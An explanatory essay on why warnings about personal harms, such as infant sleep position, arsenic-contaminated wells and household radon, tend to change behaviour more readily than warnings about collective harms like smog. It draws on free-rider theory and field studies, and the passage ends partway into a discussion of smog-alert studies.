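# How warnings about personal harm and warnings about collective harm change what people do

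## Who is protected when a warning is heeded

A public warning gives people information about a hazard so that they will act differently. Governments, scientists, manufacturers and campaigners issue warnings about medicines, floods, diets and dirty air, and in recent years about the possibility of very large-scale harm from advanced AI. Some warnings change what people do within a few years without a law, while others persuade nearly everybody but change very little until a government acts. One explanation is that the difference depends on who benefits when a person heeds the warning. On this account, information alone may be enough if that person benefits, but if the benefit goes mostly to other people, information works mainly through collective institutions such as laws, taxes, standards and treaties.

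The advice to put babies to sleep on their backs is a well-known success. In the late 1980s, researchers documented that sleeping on the front was a major risk factor for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. National campaigns then gave parents this advice. The review *Sudden Infant Death Syndrome* reports that deaths fell by well over 50% in most countries, with much of the fall in the first few years of the campaigns.

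Seatbelt use, by contrast, rose mainly after laws made wearing a belt compulsory. Publicity about belts was common before most countries required them, but many drivers left them undone, even though a belt protects the person who wears it.

Both warnings are about personal harm, because they mostly protect the person or organisation that acts on them, or that person's own child. One worked quickly and the other needed the police, so people's responses must depend on more than who is protected.

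A warning about car exhaust is a collective-harm warning, because most of the benefit of heeding it goes to other people. A driver who leaves the car at home after learning that exhaust damages lungs still breathes essentially the same air. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same point about a person who drives a cleaner car, which helps everybody a little, but too little for anyone to notice, including the owner.

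Smog is also a shared harm. It falls on everyone, including those who cause it, and no one person's restraint noticeably reduces it. Other pollution is an externalised harm, which falls mainly on people who did not cause it, as when a factory empties its waste into a river and only the towns downstream drink the water. The driver who adds to smog has at least a selfish reason to want cleaner air, while the factory's owners have no such reason to want a cleaner river.

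### When information is enough

A simple model makes the difference more exact. A person heeds a warning if

credence × (benefit to self + weight given to others × benefit to others) > cost

Credence is how probable the person thinks it is that the warning is true, from 0 to 1. The weight is how much a dollar's gain to a stranger counts compared with a dollar's gain to oneself, from 0 for somebody wholly selfish to 1 for somebody wholly impartial. In this model, information affects behavior only by raising credence, which cannot go above 1. So if the bracket is smaller than the cost, even a person who is certain the warning is true will not heed it, and better evidence or a clearer leaflet will not change that.

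Parents of a newborn are at the other extreme. According to *Cardiac Ion Channelopathies and the Sudden Infant Death Syndrome*, SIDS killed around 1.4 or 1.5 of every 1,000 babies born in the United States in the 1980s. *Sudden infant death syndrome prevention* collects case-control studies, which compare babies who died with similar babies who did not, and gives odds of SIDS between 2.3 and 13.1 times higher for babies sleeping on their fronts than for those on their backs. Putting a baby to sleep on its back takes a few seconds and may make the baby fussier, but it meaningfully reduces the parents' chance of losing their child. A parent who thinks the advice is only 10% likely to be right should still follow it.

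*Prevalence and associated factors of supine sleep position in 3-month-old infants* reports that more parents put babies to sleep on their backs after the American "Back to Sleep" campaign began in 1994. The American rate of sudden infant death fell steeply during the 1990s, as back-sleeping spread, and settled at 0.5 to 0.6 per 1,000. Compliance was never complete, even though the precaution was free and could save a baby's life. *Infant Care Practices, Caregiver Awareness of Safe Sleep Advice*, a review of studies from several countries, found that 96.7% of parents in one Japanese group used only the back position, compared with 48.9% in one American group.

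Warnings on household products seem to work similarly. *Informational Regulation of Consumer Health Risks* (1986) surveyed almost 400 consumers and found that their precautions were in line with the level of risk on the label and with what the precautions were worth to them. It recommends hazard information as an alternative to more direct regulation, which is reasonable for products that mainly endanger their buyers.

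Seatbelts fit the model less well. Their benefit over a lifetime of driving is large, but a driver decides trip by trip, and on any one trip a serious crash is very unlikely while the nuisance of the strap is certain. A driver who weighed the risk against the nuisance correctly would still buckle up, so people probably don't always make that calculation.

In a hypothetical city with 4 million people and 2 million cars, a smog warning, if true, means that each resident would gain $5 worth of health on a day when nobody drove. Staying home costs a driver $3. The total gain is $20 million, so if harm rises in proportion to traffic, each driver who stays home gives the city about $10 worth of health. The driver's own share of that, split among 4 million residents, is $0.0000025.

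If the driver is completely certain that the warning is true, the bracket is $0.0000025 plus the weight times $10. It exceeds $3 only if a stranger's gain counts for at least about 30% as much as the driver's own, which is a lot of concern to expect for people the driver will never meet.

Suppose instead that the city votes on a rule to keep every car at home. The driver still pays $3 but now receives the full $5 if the warning is true, so the driver expects to gain from the rule if they think the warning is more than 60% likely to be true.

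| Credence | Driver's expected gain from staying home alone | Weight on strangers needed to stay home alone | Driver's expected gain from a rule binding everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.00000125 | 60% | $2.50 |
| 0.7 | $0.00000175 | 43% | $3.50 |
| 1.0 | $0.0000025 | 30% | $5.00 |

News that raises credence from 0.5 to 0.7 thus changes the rule from harmful to beneficial on balance, so a driver who votes on self-interest switches to supporting it. The news changes how the driver drives only if they give strangers a weight between 43% and 60%.

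Concern for others widens the gap between how people vote and how they drive. The city as a whole gains from the rule once credence passes 0.3, because the expected health gain then exceeds the $6 million total cost to drivers. A voter compares that whole gain with a personal cost of $3, so someone who cares far too little about strangers to leave the car at home can still vote for the rule for their sake. Concern for others matters most when the harm falls on people other than those who cause it. If all the drivers lived outside the smog, a purely selfish driver would lose $3 under the rule at every level of credence, and the rule would depend on support from residents or from drivers who cared about them.

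### Self-protection and free riding

The driver in the example could also shut the windows and stay indoors. That is self-protection, an action that lowers a person's own risk without removing the hazard for others. The term comes from the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, who used it more narrowly in 1972. *Self-Insurance and Self-Protection as Public Goods* (Lohse, Robledo and Schmidt, 2010) explains that their "self-protection" makes a loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does, while their "self-insurance" makes it smaller, as a safe does. Both count as self-protection here, because neither stops the burglar from trying another house.

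News about smog can warn someone with asthma of personal harm and warn the same person, as a driver, of collective harm, so the two kinds of warning don't always divide neatly. Self-protection can also weaken the case for removing the hazard. In Lohse and colleagues' model, people who can buy ordinary insurance contribute less to a public good that reduces risk, and the efficient amount of that good falls too. Their model concerns bought insurance, but a household with a good air filter has a similar reason to care less about traffic rules.

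Some hazards leave individuals few ways to protect themselves. Shogren (1990), in *Information and Collective Risk Reduction*, gives the example of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. People took iodine tablets, but most other private precautions were too expensive or complicated to be worthwhile for one person. Collective relief efforts were needed to reduce the risk and even to tell people what little they could do for themselves.

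A driver who keeps driving while others stay home is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to produce it. In the classic account, *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act to further a common interest unless somebody compels them or rewards each of them separately for contributing. Many social scientists before him had assumed that people with a common interest would naturally act on it. Olson added that his claim holds "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group" about the goal and how to reach it. In the model above, complete agreement means that everybody has a credence of 1, so on Olson's account an information campaign could convince everybody and still not reduce the smog.

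Olson made an exception for small groups. If the $10 benefit of one person's restraint were shared among three neighbours, including that person, instead of 4 million residents, each would receive $3.33, and the one who paid $3 would come out ahead. The philosopher David Hume made the same point in the eighteenth century. He argued that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own together, but a thousand people cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Olson thought that even small groups usually make less voluntary effort than would be best for them. His exception matters wherever a few large firms or governments create a hazard.

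Information can also change what people expect of each other, which the simple model leaves out. Shogren analysed people who contribute to a joint programme without knowing how well other people's contributions will protect them. Suppose they become more certain that those contributions protect them well. If the programme reduces the size of a loss, then under fairly ordinary assumptions about attitudes to risk they contribute less, because they can rely on the others. If it reduces the probability of the loss, they may contribute more or less. The result is purely theoretical, but it gives a reason to doubt that telling people "everyone is doing their part" always helps.

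### Do people reason like this?

Olson's argument assumes that people are self-interested, but many also care about others. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the hundreds who joined the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, hardly any of whom can have expected to face execution. How much weight people give to others is therefore an open question, as is whether that weight changes with the situation.

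The weight people give to others' welfare does not seem to be fixed. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes an experiment in which participants could vote for redistribution across a whole group or give money individually to poorer members. They were more willing to vote for redistribution than to make a gift that would be split evenly among the poor participants or go to one chosen at random. In larger groups, both kinds of gift fell while voting held steady. This is close to what the driver example predicts. But participants gave to a single matched partner about as readily as they voted, whatever the size of the group. In the model, a dollar does as much good for a random stranger as for a partner, so the weight must have changed. People seem to care more when one identifiable person depends on them, which is not the case for a driver adding to smog.

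Surveys about real causes show a smaller gap. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked more than 3,500 people whether they would support causes with a donation, with a call for government action, or with both. Most chose a mixture. According to AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a summary from an association of agricultural economists, between 10% and 25% of Americans approved of public action but would not donate. The donations were hypothetical and cost respondents nothing, so the true gap is probably wider. Even so, people who would vote for the rule and do nothing else seem to be a minority.

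The model also assumes that people keep their own risk and everyone's risk apart in their minds. There is good evidence that they do. Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, distinguishes personal risk, the risk people see to themselves, from general risk, the risk they see to others. People rate most hazards as a bigger danger to others. The gap is large for smoking and small for nuclear power, and it grows with the control that people believe they have. (This may be part of the trouble with seatbelt advice, since a driver holds the wheel.)

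Sjöberg found that demand for government action on lifestyle hazards such as smoking is linked mostly to how people judge the general risk. For technology and the environment, where people feel little control, it is linked more to how they judge their personal risk, even though a policy on pollution affects everyone. We would expect this pattern from the driver's vote, because people who cannot protect themselves want a rule for their own sake, while people who think they can look after themselves want one for the sake of others.

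Another of Sjöberg's results is harder to reconcile with the model. *Consequences of perceived risk* (Sjöberg, 1999) found that people's ratings of how big a risk is mostly follow its probability, while their demand for reducing it and their attitudes to protective action follow how bad the outcome would be. If so, raising credence from 0.5 to 0.7 may change fewer votes than the model predicts, and news that the harm is worse than people thought may change more, since it changes the bracket as well as the credence. Such news would still have little effect on the selfish driver, for whom the health gain would have to be 1.2 million times larger to justify staying home. It would have more effect on an altruistic driver, because a gain ten times larger cuts the necessary weight from 30% to 3%.

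One study of the Covid-19 pandemic goes against the idea that self-interest drives precaution. In *Perceptions of personal and public risk*, Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022) surveyed 1,145 Americans in late March 2020 and 683 of them again a month later. People who thought the virus a serious danger to the population were much more likely to report keeping their distance, washing their hands and staying away from other people's homes. Those who thought themselves at unusually high risk were no more likely than anyone else to report these precautions. The pattern held in the second survey, which used more closely matched questions about the two risks.

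Taken at face value, the answers suggest that people were heeding a warning for the public's sake. But the answers are self-reports, and states were issuing stay-at-home orders at the time, so law and personal choice are hard to separate. Also, about 98% of those surveyed twice counted as compliant each time, so each round had fewer than twenty noncompliant people for comparison.

A link between belief and behaviour also does not show that the belief caused the behaviour. *Risk Perceptions and Protective Behaviors* (Costa-Font, Rossello-Roig and colleagues, 2026) used American surveys from 2020 and 2023 and a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of risk beliefs from other differences between people. Risk beliefs were associated with several precautions but appeared to cause only one, consulting a doctor by phone or online, which rose by about one percentage point. If this is right,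 information about risk may change individual behaviour less than the model implies, even when the risk is one's own.

### From information to rules

Information can also change behaviour by the institutional route, in which it changes a law, tax, standard, treaty or company rule instead of persuading each person. A law against driving on smoggy days adds a fine to the price of going out. A tax also raises the price but leaves driving legal, and in the example any charge above $3 a day makes staying home the cheaper choice. A technical standard applies to the manufacturer, so the car pollutes less whoever drives it. Treaties apply to governments, which face the drivers' problem on a larger scale whenever one country's restraint mostly benefits others. A company can change its own rules, for instance by requiring cleaner vans or refusing to insure a dangerous practice. Once such a rule is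 in force, the driver no longer has to believe the warning, though the people who make and maintain the rule still do.

A common rule also removes the temptation to free ride when people choose whether to adopt it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person voting on whether everyone must pay cannot free ride, because the good will be provided only if everyone contributes. John Stuart Mill made the same argument in 1848 for legal limits on working hours. Every worker might prefer a nine-hour day for all, but each would earn more by working a tenth hour while the others stopped, so only a law could secure the shorter day.

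But the rule is itself a shared benefit, and somebody has to work for it. One vote among millions almost never decides an election, and learning enough to vote well takes time, so the selfish driver who would gain from a smog rule has little reason to help bring it about. The Encyclopedia describes two ways such rules can still get made. Politicians may take up a cause because it wins them votes, and organisations may attract members with private benefits, as the Sierra Club does with its outdoor trips, and then use the size of their membership to lobby. Each citizen therefore has to do much less under the institutional route than under the individual one, but without organisers even a widely believed warning may not lead to a rule.

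The claim that collective-harm warnings work mainly by this route would be weaker if personal-harm warnings turned out to fail as often. If people learn of a danger in their own homes, have a cheap remedy to hand, and mostly leave it alone, then information alone might do little, whoever it is meant to protect. Low seatbelt use before the laws is already some evidence for this. The claim would be damaged more if individuals heeded collective-harm warnings by giving up something they value to spare strangers before any law, tax or employer required it. The Covid survey is weak evidence that they do. Timing can help separate voluntary changes from those caused by rules, since a rule cannot have caused a change that came before it unless people expected the rule. The claim would also suffer if institutions proved no more responsive than individuals, and warnings that nearly everyone believed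 led to neither restraint nor rules.

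## Arsenic in wells and radon in homes

Arsenic in drinking water and radon in indoor air are natural poisons that nobody can see, taste or smell. Both can take decades to cause cancer, and a household that heeds a warning about either gets nearly all of the protection. People's different responses to the two suggest that private benefit is not enough to make a warning work. Large numbers of villagers in Bangladesh stopped drinking from contaminated wells after somebody tested the water and painted the pump to show the result, but most American homeowners have never tested for radon, even though test kits are cheap.

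### Red wells and green wells

Until the 1970s most people in Bangladesh drank pond water, which spread diseases that killed many infants. UNICEF and the government encouraged villagers to switch to tube wells, narrow pipes with hand pumps that bring up groundwater. A family could afford its own well, and by 1990 more than 90% of the population drank groundwater. Nobody knew then that much of it contained arsenic from the surrounding sediment.

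Between 1999 and 2003, a programme set up by the World Bank tested five million wells in Bangladesh for free, according to *Evolution of households' responses to the groundwater arsenic crisis in Bangladesh* (Balasubramanya, Pfaff and colleagues, 2013). Testers painted a pump red if its water had more than 50 parts per billion (ppb) of arsenic, the national standard, and green if it had less. *Impact on arsenic exposure of a growing proportion of untested wells* (George, Graziano and colleagues, 2012) reports 1.4 million red wells and 3.5 million green ones. The World Health Organization's guideline is 10 ppb, so some of the green wells were not especially safe either.

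The harm from arsenic in well water is large but slow. *Impact of a randomized controlled trial in arsenic risk communication* (Bennear, Tarozzi and colleagues, 2012) cites an estimate from Araihazar, a sub-district near Dhaka, that drinking water with more than 150 ppb of arsenic almost doubles the death rate compared with water below 10 ppb. The first effects take 5 to 15 years to appear, and cancers take 20 or more. In the paper's own survey in Araihazar, 61% of households had unsafe wells, but only 1% of people reported any symptoms.

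People with an unsafe well can usually find a safe one nearby, because arsenic levels vary so much over short distances. The two are often a few dozen metres apart, and 94% of the households in that survey lived within 100 metres of a safe well.

Madajewicz, Pfaff and colleagues (2007), in *Can information alone change behavior?*, measured how information by itself affected which wells people used. A team from Columbia University had tested wells across 25 square kilometres of Araihazar and gone door to door to tell households their results. Arsenic levels were unrelated to the type of household that owned the well, so the households with safe wells make a fair comparison group. Learning that its well was unsafe raised the probability that a household switched to another well within a year by 0.37. Those who switched spent fifteen times as long fetching water as before, to avoid an illness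 that might be twenty years away.

General information changed behaviour much less. Households that had heard about arsenic on television, but had no result for their own well, did not switch wells. Madajewicz and colleagues found that the media conveyed general facts about arsenic as effectively as the doorstep visits did, and for less money. But a family that knows only that nearly a third of the country's wells are unsafe has no reason to think its neighbours' water is any better than its own.

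Fewer people switched wells where the testers did not stay. Chen, van Geen and colleagues (2007) report in *Reduction in Urinary Arsenic Levels in Response to Arsenic Mitigation Efforts* that 58% of participants with unsafe wells switched in the area where the Columbia team kept working. Where UNICEF had organised the testing, 38% did. Pfaff, Schoenfeld Walker and colleagues report a figure of 27% for the adjoining part of Araihazar, where the national programme tested the wells and left. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher rate in their area to their team's continued presence. Nobody assigned these areas at random, so other differences between them may have contributed. The reported switching seems to have been real, because arsenic in urine fell among people who said they had switched and changed little among those who said they had not.

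### How long the warning lasted

Balasubramanya and colleagues returned in 2008 to villages that the national programme had tested, to see whether households had gone back to their own pumps or the owners of safe wells had tired of sharing them. They concentrated on households that remembered both their test result and what they had done about it. Of those with unsafe wells, 16% had switched by 2005. Three years later, 88% of those that had switched were still using the same new well, and none had gone back to the old one.

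Of the households that had not switched wells by 2005, 17% did so over the next three years, although nobody had retested the wells since. The researchers suggest that people may have learned from watching their neighbours, either that the risk was serious or that using somebody else's pump was not so bad. Even so, 59% of all surveyed households with unsafe results had never switched by 2008.

By then the paint had mostly washed off, and 22% of households no longer reported their result correctly. This was harmful because, among households that had changed their minds about whether their well was safe, 26% of those with safe wells switched away from them, while only 11% of those with unsafe wells did. A warning about a permanent hazard apparently needs repeating even when it works.

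Two colours of paint also leave out a lot of information. Switching from a well with 400 ppb to one with 200 ppb does more good than switching from 60 to 30, but the first two wells are both red, so the paint gives people no reason to switch. Bennear and colleagues tested whether a fuller message would help. In 43 villages, every household learned its well's arsenic level and whether this was above the national standard. In some villages, chosen at random, surveyors only advised people to use a well below 50 ppb. In the others, they added that less arsenic is always better and that people should look for the well with the least.

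Seven to nine months later, 35% of households with unsafe wells had switched, compared with 7% of those with safe ones. The fuller message seems to have reduced switching by six or seven percentage points, although that could be chance, and the data rule out an increase of more than about two points. An exploratory analysis suggests that the fuller message encouraged people whose wells were just over the safety limit to switch, but discouraged those with the worst wells. Perhaps some of them concluded that it was too late to bother after years of heavy exposure. This is a guess, because the researchers did not design the trial to test it.

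### Buying a test and finding safe water

The Bangladeshi programme gave people free tests they had not asked for. In *Demand for environmental quality information and households’ response*, Barnwal, van Geen and colleagues (2017) instead offered tests for sale in 26 villages in the Indian state of Bihar. They set the price at random for each village, from 10 to 50 rupees, and repeated the offer two years later. At 10 rupees (about 15 US cents), 69% of households bought a test, but at 50 rupees, slightly less than the average daily income per person, only 22% did. Nearly everybody in four pilot villages had accepted a free test, so even the lowest price deterred almost a third of households.

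About a third of test buyers with unsafe wells had switched to a safer one three months later, while hardly anybody with a safe well had switched. Households that paid more for the test were no more likely to act on the result. This counts against the idea that charging for the test screens out people who would ignore the result.

Some households hid bad test results, which also kept the warning from anyone else who drank from the pump. The testers had fixed a coloured metal plate to each pump, and two years later the red plates had disappeared more often than the rest. Barnwal and colleagues estimate that about half of the households with highly contaminated wells were hiding or misreporting the result, and that households owning consumer durables were about twice as likely to do so. They suspect the reason was stigma or worry about property values. The worry about property values has some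 basis, since they cite American research in which house prices fell temporarily by about 1% for every extra 10 ppb of arsenic in the well.

A household with an unsafe well also needs a safe one it can use. In the Bihar survey, 90% of households said they preferred to exchange water within their own caste or among relatives, so a safe well next door may be no use to a family of a different caste. And since many households had not bought a test, fewer wells carried a plate showing that they were safe. Households need their neighbours' test results to find a safe well, so the benefit of testing is partly shared, even though arsenic poisoning is a personal harm.

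A more recent trial in Bihar shows that knowledge can change behaviour very little without that second piece of information. *An information intervention in India reduces consumption of arsenic-contaminated drinking water* (Priyam, Salicath and Sutter, 2026) reports on 2,334 households in low-caste hamlets. Some household heads watched an eight-minute film about arsenic and learned whether their own drinking water was safe, while others watched a film about tigers. Before the trial, fewer than 2% of those assigned to the arsenic film knew anything about arsenic. A year later, 86% of those who had watched it individually did. The share of households treating their water in a recommended way rose by only about six percentage points, to 8% or 9%. The share drinking unsafe water fell by about seven points among those who had watched the arsenic film individually, although this result weakens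 once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested.

No household switched to another tube well. The campaign mostly promoted other remedies, such as letting water stand overnight, so the result doesn't clearly show whether people would switch. Still, it differs sharply from the result in Araihazar, where fieldworkers had tested whole villages and people could see which pumps were safe.

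In *Low-cost informational intervention reduced drinking water arsenic exposure in Bangladesh*, Reddy, van Velden and colleagues (2023) gave each household its own arsenic result and a list of better water sources nearby, and offered to test one more source for free. Within weeks, 37% of these households had changed their source or treatment, compared with 10% of those still waiting for the information. The share of informed households drinking water with more than 50 ppb of arsenic fell from 71% to 57%. Repeating this help for some of them a year later led more households to change their source but did not reduce their exposure further.

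Many of the rest may have had no good option. J-PAL's *Belief Formation of Risks of Arsenic in Bangladesh* ranks deep tube wells as the most common remedy after switching, and notes that piped water, rainwater and filters reach very few people because of their cost. Deep wells can draw water from below the contaminated layers, but the poorest households usually can't afford to drill them. A neighbourhood could share a well, but each household has a reason to let the others pay for it, so people with no safe well nearby generally need help from a government or a charity. Even that is not enough in most spots where Reddy and colleagues worked, because the geology makes deep wells impractical. They report that about 17 million people in Bangladesh still drink water with more arsenic than the national standard allows.

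The best-known success of "information alone" depended heavily on public institutions. A government programme paid for the well tests, sent people to do them and displayed the results. It did not have to force anybody to switch wells, because once people knew which ones were safe, self-interest gave them much of the motivation they needed.

### Radon

Radon is a radioactive gas that forms as uranium in the soil decays. It can seep into buildings and build up indoors. It is the second leading cause of lung cancer after smoking. *Experimental Evidence for Stages of Health Behavior Change* (Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues, 1998) cites estimates of 7,000 to 30,000 deaths a year in the United States. About 6% of American homes had radon levels above 4 picocuries per litre of air, the point at which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommends action.

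A homeowner can test for radon by leaving a small detector in a room and then sending it to a laboratory. In the late 1990s the American Lung Association sold short-term kits for $7 and long-term ones for $16. Repair usually means hiring a contractor to install a pipe and fan that draw air from beneath the floor and release it outdoors, which typically costs between $1,000 and a few thousand dollars. A test protects people only if a bad result leads to a repair, so an owner who expects not to pay for the repair has little reason to buy the kit.

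Early researchers asked whether better wording would help. *Communication about environmental health risks*, a systematic review, describes an experiment by Johnson, Fisher, Smith and Desvousges, who placed radon monitors in 2,300 homes in New York State. Homeowners received their readings with booklets that presented the same facts in different ways. The booklets varied in whether they relied on numbers or descriptions, and in whether they told people what to do or coaxed them. According to Bennear and colleagues, Smith's team found that people did more to reduce their radon when given a plain description and advice tied to a single threshold than when given richer numerical information. This agrees with the arsenic trial, in which the fuller message had no additional effect. But everyone who received a booklet also had a monitor and a reading, so the experiment could not show how to get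 people to test.

Convincing people that they are at risk does not seem to be enough to get them to test their homes. *Perceived susceptibility and self-protective behavior* (Weinstein, Sandman and Roberts, 1991) describes an experiment with 647 people. The researchers telephoned some of them to explain that they lived in a high-risk area for radon, then sent them a personal letter. These people became more willing to admit that their own homes might have high levels, but they did not order more test kits than people who had received only general advice.

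Weinstein, Lyon and colleagues then compared a message about risk with a message about how easy it is to test. They chose Columbus, Ohio, where 64% to 75% of homes had radon above the EPA's level. Among homeowners who met the study's basic conditions, more than 96% had heard of radon, but only 29% had tested for it, and another 18% had decided not to.

The researchers showed volunteers a short film of basic facts, then kept the 1,897 who were undecided about testing or who had decided to test but had not yet done so. They randomly assigned these people to four groups. One group watched a film arguing that homes in Columbus were likely to have a problem, with local measurements and an interview with a local homeowner. Another watched a film on how to choose, buy and use a test kit, and received an order form. The third group got both films and the form, and the fourth got neither film.

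The film about risk was relatively better at getting undecided people to decide to test, while the practical film was relatively better at getting people who had already decided to order a kit. Among the undecided, 18.7% of those who saw both films ordered a kit within about ten weeks, compared with 5.1% of those who saw neither. That is a large improvement, but four out of five undecided people who saw both films still did not order a $7 test for a poison that was probably in their own house. The participants were volunteers, and 77% of the whole sample had college degrees, so other homeowners might well have ordered fewer kits.

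A cheaper approach has since done better. Timmons and Lunn (2023), in *Behaviourally-Informed Household Communications Increase Uptake of Radon Tests*, sent letters to 3,500 Irish households in high-risk areas. The official letter led 22% to take up a test. A simpler letter that gave the risk as a count of homes, along with several other changes, raised this to 33%. Uptake was 30% when the simpler letter came in a redesigned envelope, and 26% when a map of local radon risk was added as well. An earlier Irish experiment, *Using information provision and interactive risk maps to motivate testing for radon* (2022), had found that interactive maps increased people's stated willingness to test. The contrast is a good reason to be wary of studies that measure only intentions.

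Without a campaign, radon testing can be very rare. *Economic valuation of health benefits from using geologic data* puts the rate in Kentucky at about 1.7 homes per 10,000 each month, rising to 1.9 after officials began using geological maps in their messages. At the higher rate, testing every home in the state would take more than 400 years. The increase amounts to 359 more homes tested a year, of which about 151 would have high levels. If a fifth of those owners paid for repairs, as the study assumes, the new messages would lead to 30 repaired homes a year in a state with 1.7 million households.

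### After a bad result

The contrast between arsenic and radon becomes much smaller once people have a bad result. *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model* followed people who had decided to test for radon. Of the 1,046 who tested, 527 had levels above the World Health Organization's guideline, and 176 of them later said they had acted to reduce those levels. That is 47.5% of those who answered a follow-up survey, and 33% of everyone with a high result, assuming none of the others acted.

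*FRESH*, a randomised trial of a programme against radon and tobacco smoke at home, found that people were much less likely to act. Only 17% of participants with high radon in the programme group had repaired their homes after 15 months, even though they had a voucher towards the cost. The comparison group, which had no voucher, reported the same rate. Either the voucher was too small or money was not the main obstacle.

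*Use of Theory-Driven Report Back to Promote Lung Cancer Risk Reduction* reports a more encouraging result from part of the same trial. It covers 87 high-risk participants who discussed their own results with staff by telephone. Among those with high radon, average levels fell from 7.69 to 3.52 picocuries per litre over 15 months. But homes chosen for an unusually high first reading tend to have a lower second one anyway, and the full trial found no significant change in radon.

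| Hazard | Who had a result | Share acting on a bad result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | Villagers with researchers still working nearby | 58% | Chen and colleagues |
| Arsenic | Villagers after the national programme | 27% | Pfaff and colleagues |
| Arsenic | Villagers in Bihar who bought a test | About a third | Barnwal and colleagues |
| Radon | People who had already decided to test | 33% to 48% | *Using the precaution adoption process model and the health belief model* |
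| Radon | Participants in a home-health trial | 17% | *FRESH* |

These figures come from very different people and periods, and the radon studies rely on volunteers, who are probably keener than average. But the ranges overlap, which suggests that the main difference between the two warnings arises earlier, in whether people get a test at all. In Bangladesh a tester came to the yard, whereas a homeowner worried about radon usually has to order a kit, put it out and send it back. When villagers in Bihar had to pay nearly a day's income for an arsenic test, 22% bought one, the same share as the Irish households that took up a radon test after the standard letter. These matching rates suggest that people in Bangladesh didn't simply care more about their health.

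### What private benefit leaves out

Whether people act seems to depend a great deal on having a test result for their own home. Information about local radon levels did little to get people in a high-risk part of America to act, and television messages about arsenic did little in Bangladesh. A result for their own home gives people something definite to respond to, but the recent trial in Bihar shows that it is not enough on its own.

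The remedy also has to be practical and affordable. Switching wells takes effort and can be awkward with the neighbours, but it is free, and a family can start the same day. A radon repair means finding a contractor and paying a large bill. People's confidence may matter as much as the cost. In *Communicating radon risk via a smartphone app*, a small pilot study, people were more likely to order a free test kit if they thought they could use it and that testing was a good way to deal with radon. Knowledge of radon did not predict who ordered one, nor did how serious or likely people thought the danger was.

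Neighbours probably made the arsenic warning more effective too. The whole village can see a painted pump or a woman carrying water from somebody else's yard. A radon result arrives privately, and few people would notice repairs to the house next door. *Factors Associated with Residential Radon Testing Intentions* cites earlier findings that people who know somebody who has tested are more likely to decide to test, though this may be because people with anxious friends are more anxious themselves. *A cluster-based randomized controlled trial promoting community participation in arsenic mitigation efforts* (George, van Geen and colleagues, 2012) might have given better evidence, since it compared arsenic testers living in the village with testers from outside. Overall, 53% of participants with contaminated wells switched, but local testers did not reduce exposure more than outsiders did. Switching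 was more common when a tester was available in the village, so reminders may matter more than who gives them.

Finally, people need an occasion to act. Radon is no more urgent this week than last, so a sensible person can put off testing for years without deciding against it. Pennsylvania has tried to use the birth of a child as an occasion. *Increasing Residential Radon Testing Through Outreach to Families of Newborn Children* reports that hospitals requested 462,884 information packets for new parents between 2002 and 2023. Parents returned 11,556 kits, or about one for every 40 packets, and fewer than half of those who asked for a kit used it. Of the valid results, 41.8% were above the EPA's action level. New parents have a strong reason to protect their child, as the response to advice about sleeping position showed, but they are also short of time.

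A house sale is a better time to bring up radon. The buyer is about to spend a lot of money, often has an inspector in the house already, and can ask the seller to pay for any repair. In much of the United States, sellers must disclose radon results they know about, though they generally don't have to test. These rules bring up radon when somebody has a reason and the means to deal with it, but they may also discourage owners from testing before they plan to sell, since an owner who has never tested has no results to disclose. In the study of people who had decided to test, those who stopped responding after a high reading were more likely than the rest to think their house would be worth less even after repair.

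Building codes are an institutional response to a personal harm, and they don't require households to decide anything. Ireland and some American states require builders to put radon protection into certain new homes, such as a gas-tight membrane under the floor or a pipe that a fan can be added to later. These measures are much easier to install before the floor is laid, and they protect families who have never heard of radon. But the codes don't protect existing houses, so most people with high radon still depend on someone in the household deciding to test.

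## Smog alerts that ask people to stay in and to drive less

Personal-harm and collective-harm warnings are hard to compare fairly because warnings about different hazards usually have different messengers and audiences. Smog alerts allow a fairer comparison than most because a single alert often contains both kinds of warning. Officials advise people to limit hard exercise outdoors, which mostly protects those who follow the advice, and ask them to drive less, which makes the air very slightly better for everyone. If people give up jogging but not driving, doubt about the forecast or distrust of the officials is unlikely to be the reason.

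Most American smog alerts concern ground-level ozone, a gas that can cause breathing problems. It forms when nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds, both of which come partly from car exhaust, react in heat and sunlight, so it peaks on hot afternoons and forecasters can often predict bad days. Noonan (2014), in *Smoggy with a Chance of Altruism*, reports that more than 300 American cities have alerts and describes an email survey of 44 forecasting agencies. In about half the areas these agencies covered, the alerts asked people both to avoid the smog and to cut emissions. In a fifth of the areas they asked only for avoidance, and in another fifth only for lower emissions.

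Officials use smog alerts to ask people to drive less partly because this could help a city meet the federal ozone standard without new rules for drivers. Compliance depended on a city's fourth-highest daily ozone reading each year, averaged over three years, so lowering ozone on a few peak days could be enough. Georgia's plan for Atlanta relied on its voluntary ozone programme for at least 3% of the emission cuts the city needed.

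### Just above and just below the line

Comparing alert days with all other days would be misleading, because alert days are hot and sunny and people behave differently in hot weather anyway. In *Voluntary Information Programs and Environmental Regulation*, a 2009 study of the San Francisco Bay Area, Cutter and Neidell found that alert days were 14 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than other days. When they compared all days, the alerts seemed to raise ozone, even after they adjusted for the weather. This is probably because officials issued alerts when they expected ozone to be high.

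The rule for issuing alerts makes it possible to separate their effect from the effects of the weather and the ozone itself. In Atlanta, officials issued an alert if the forecast for the next day reached 85 parts per billion (ppb) of ozone, but not if it was 84. The weather on two such days is nearly the same, and ozone does not suddenly become more dangerous at 85 ppb. If behaviour changes gradually as the forecast rises to 84 and then jumps at 85, the alert is probably the cause.

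Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. They fit separate trends to the days with forecasts below and above the trigger, then measure the gap between the trends at the trigger. When Cutter and Neidell kept only Bay Area days with a forecast within 20 ppb of the trigger and adjusted for the forecast, the difference in temperature shrank from 14 degrees to about one.

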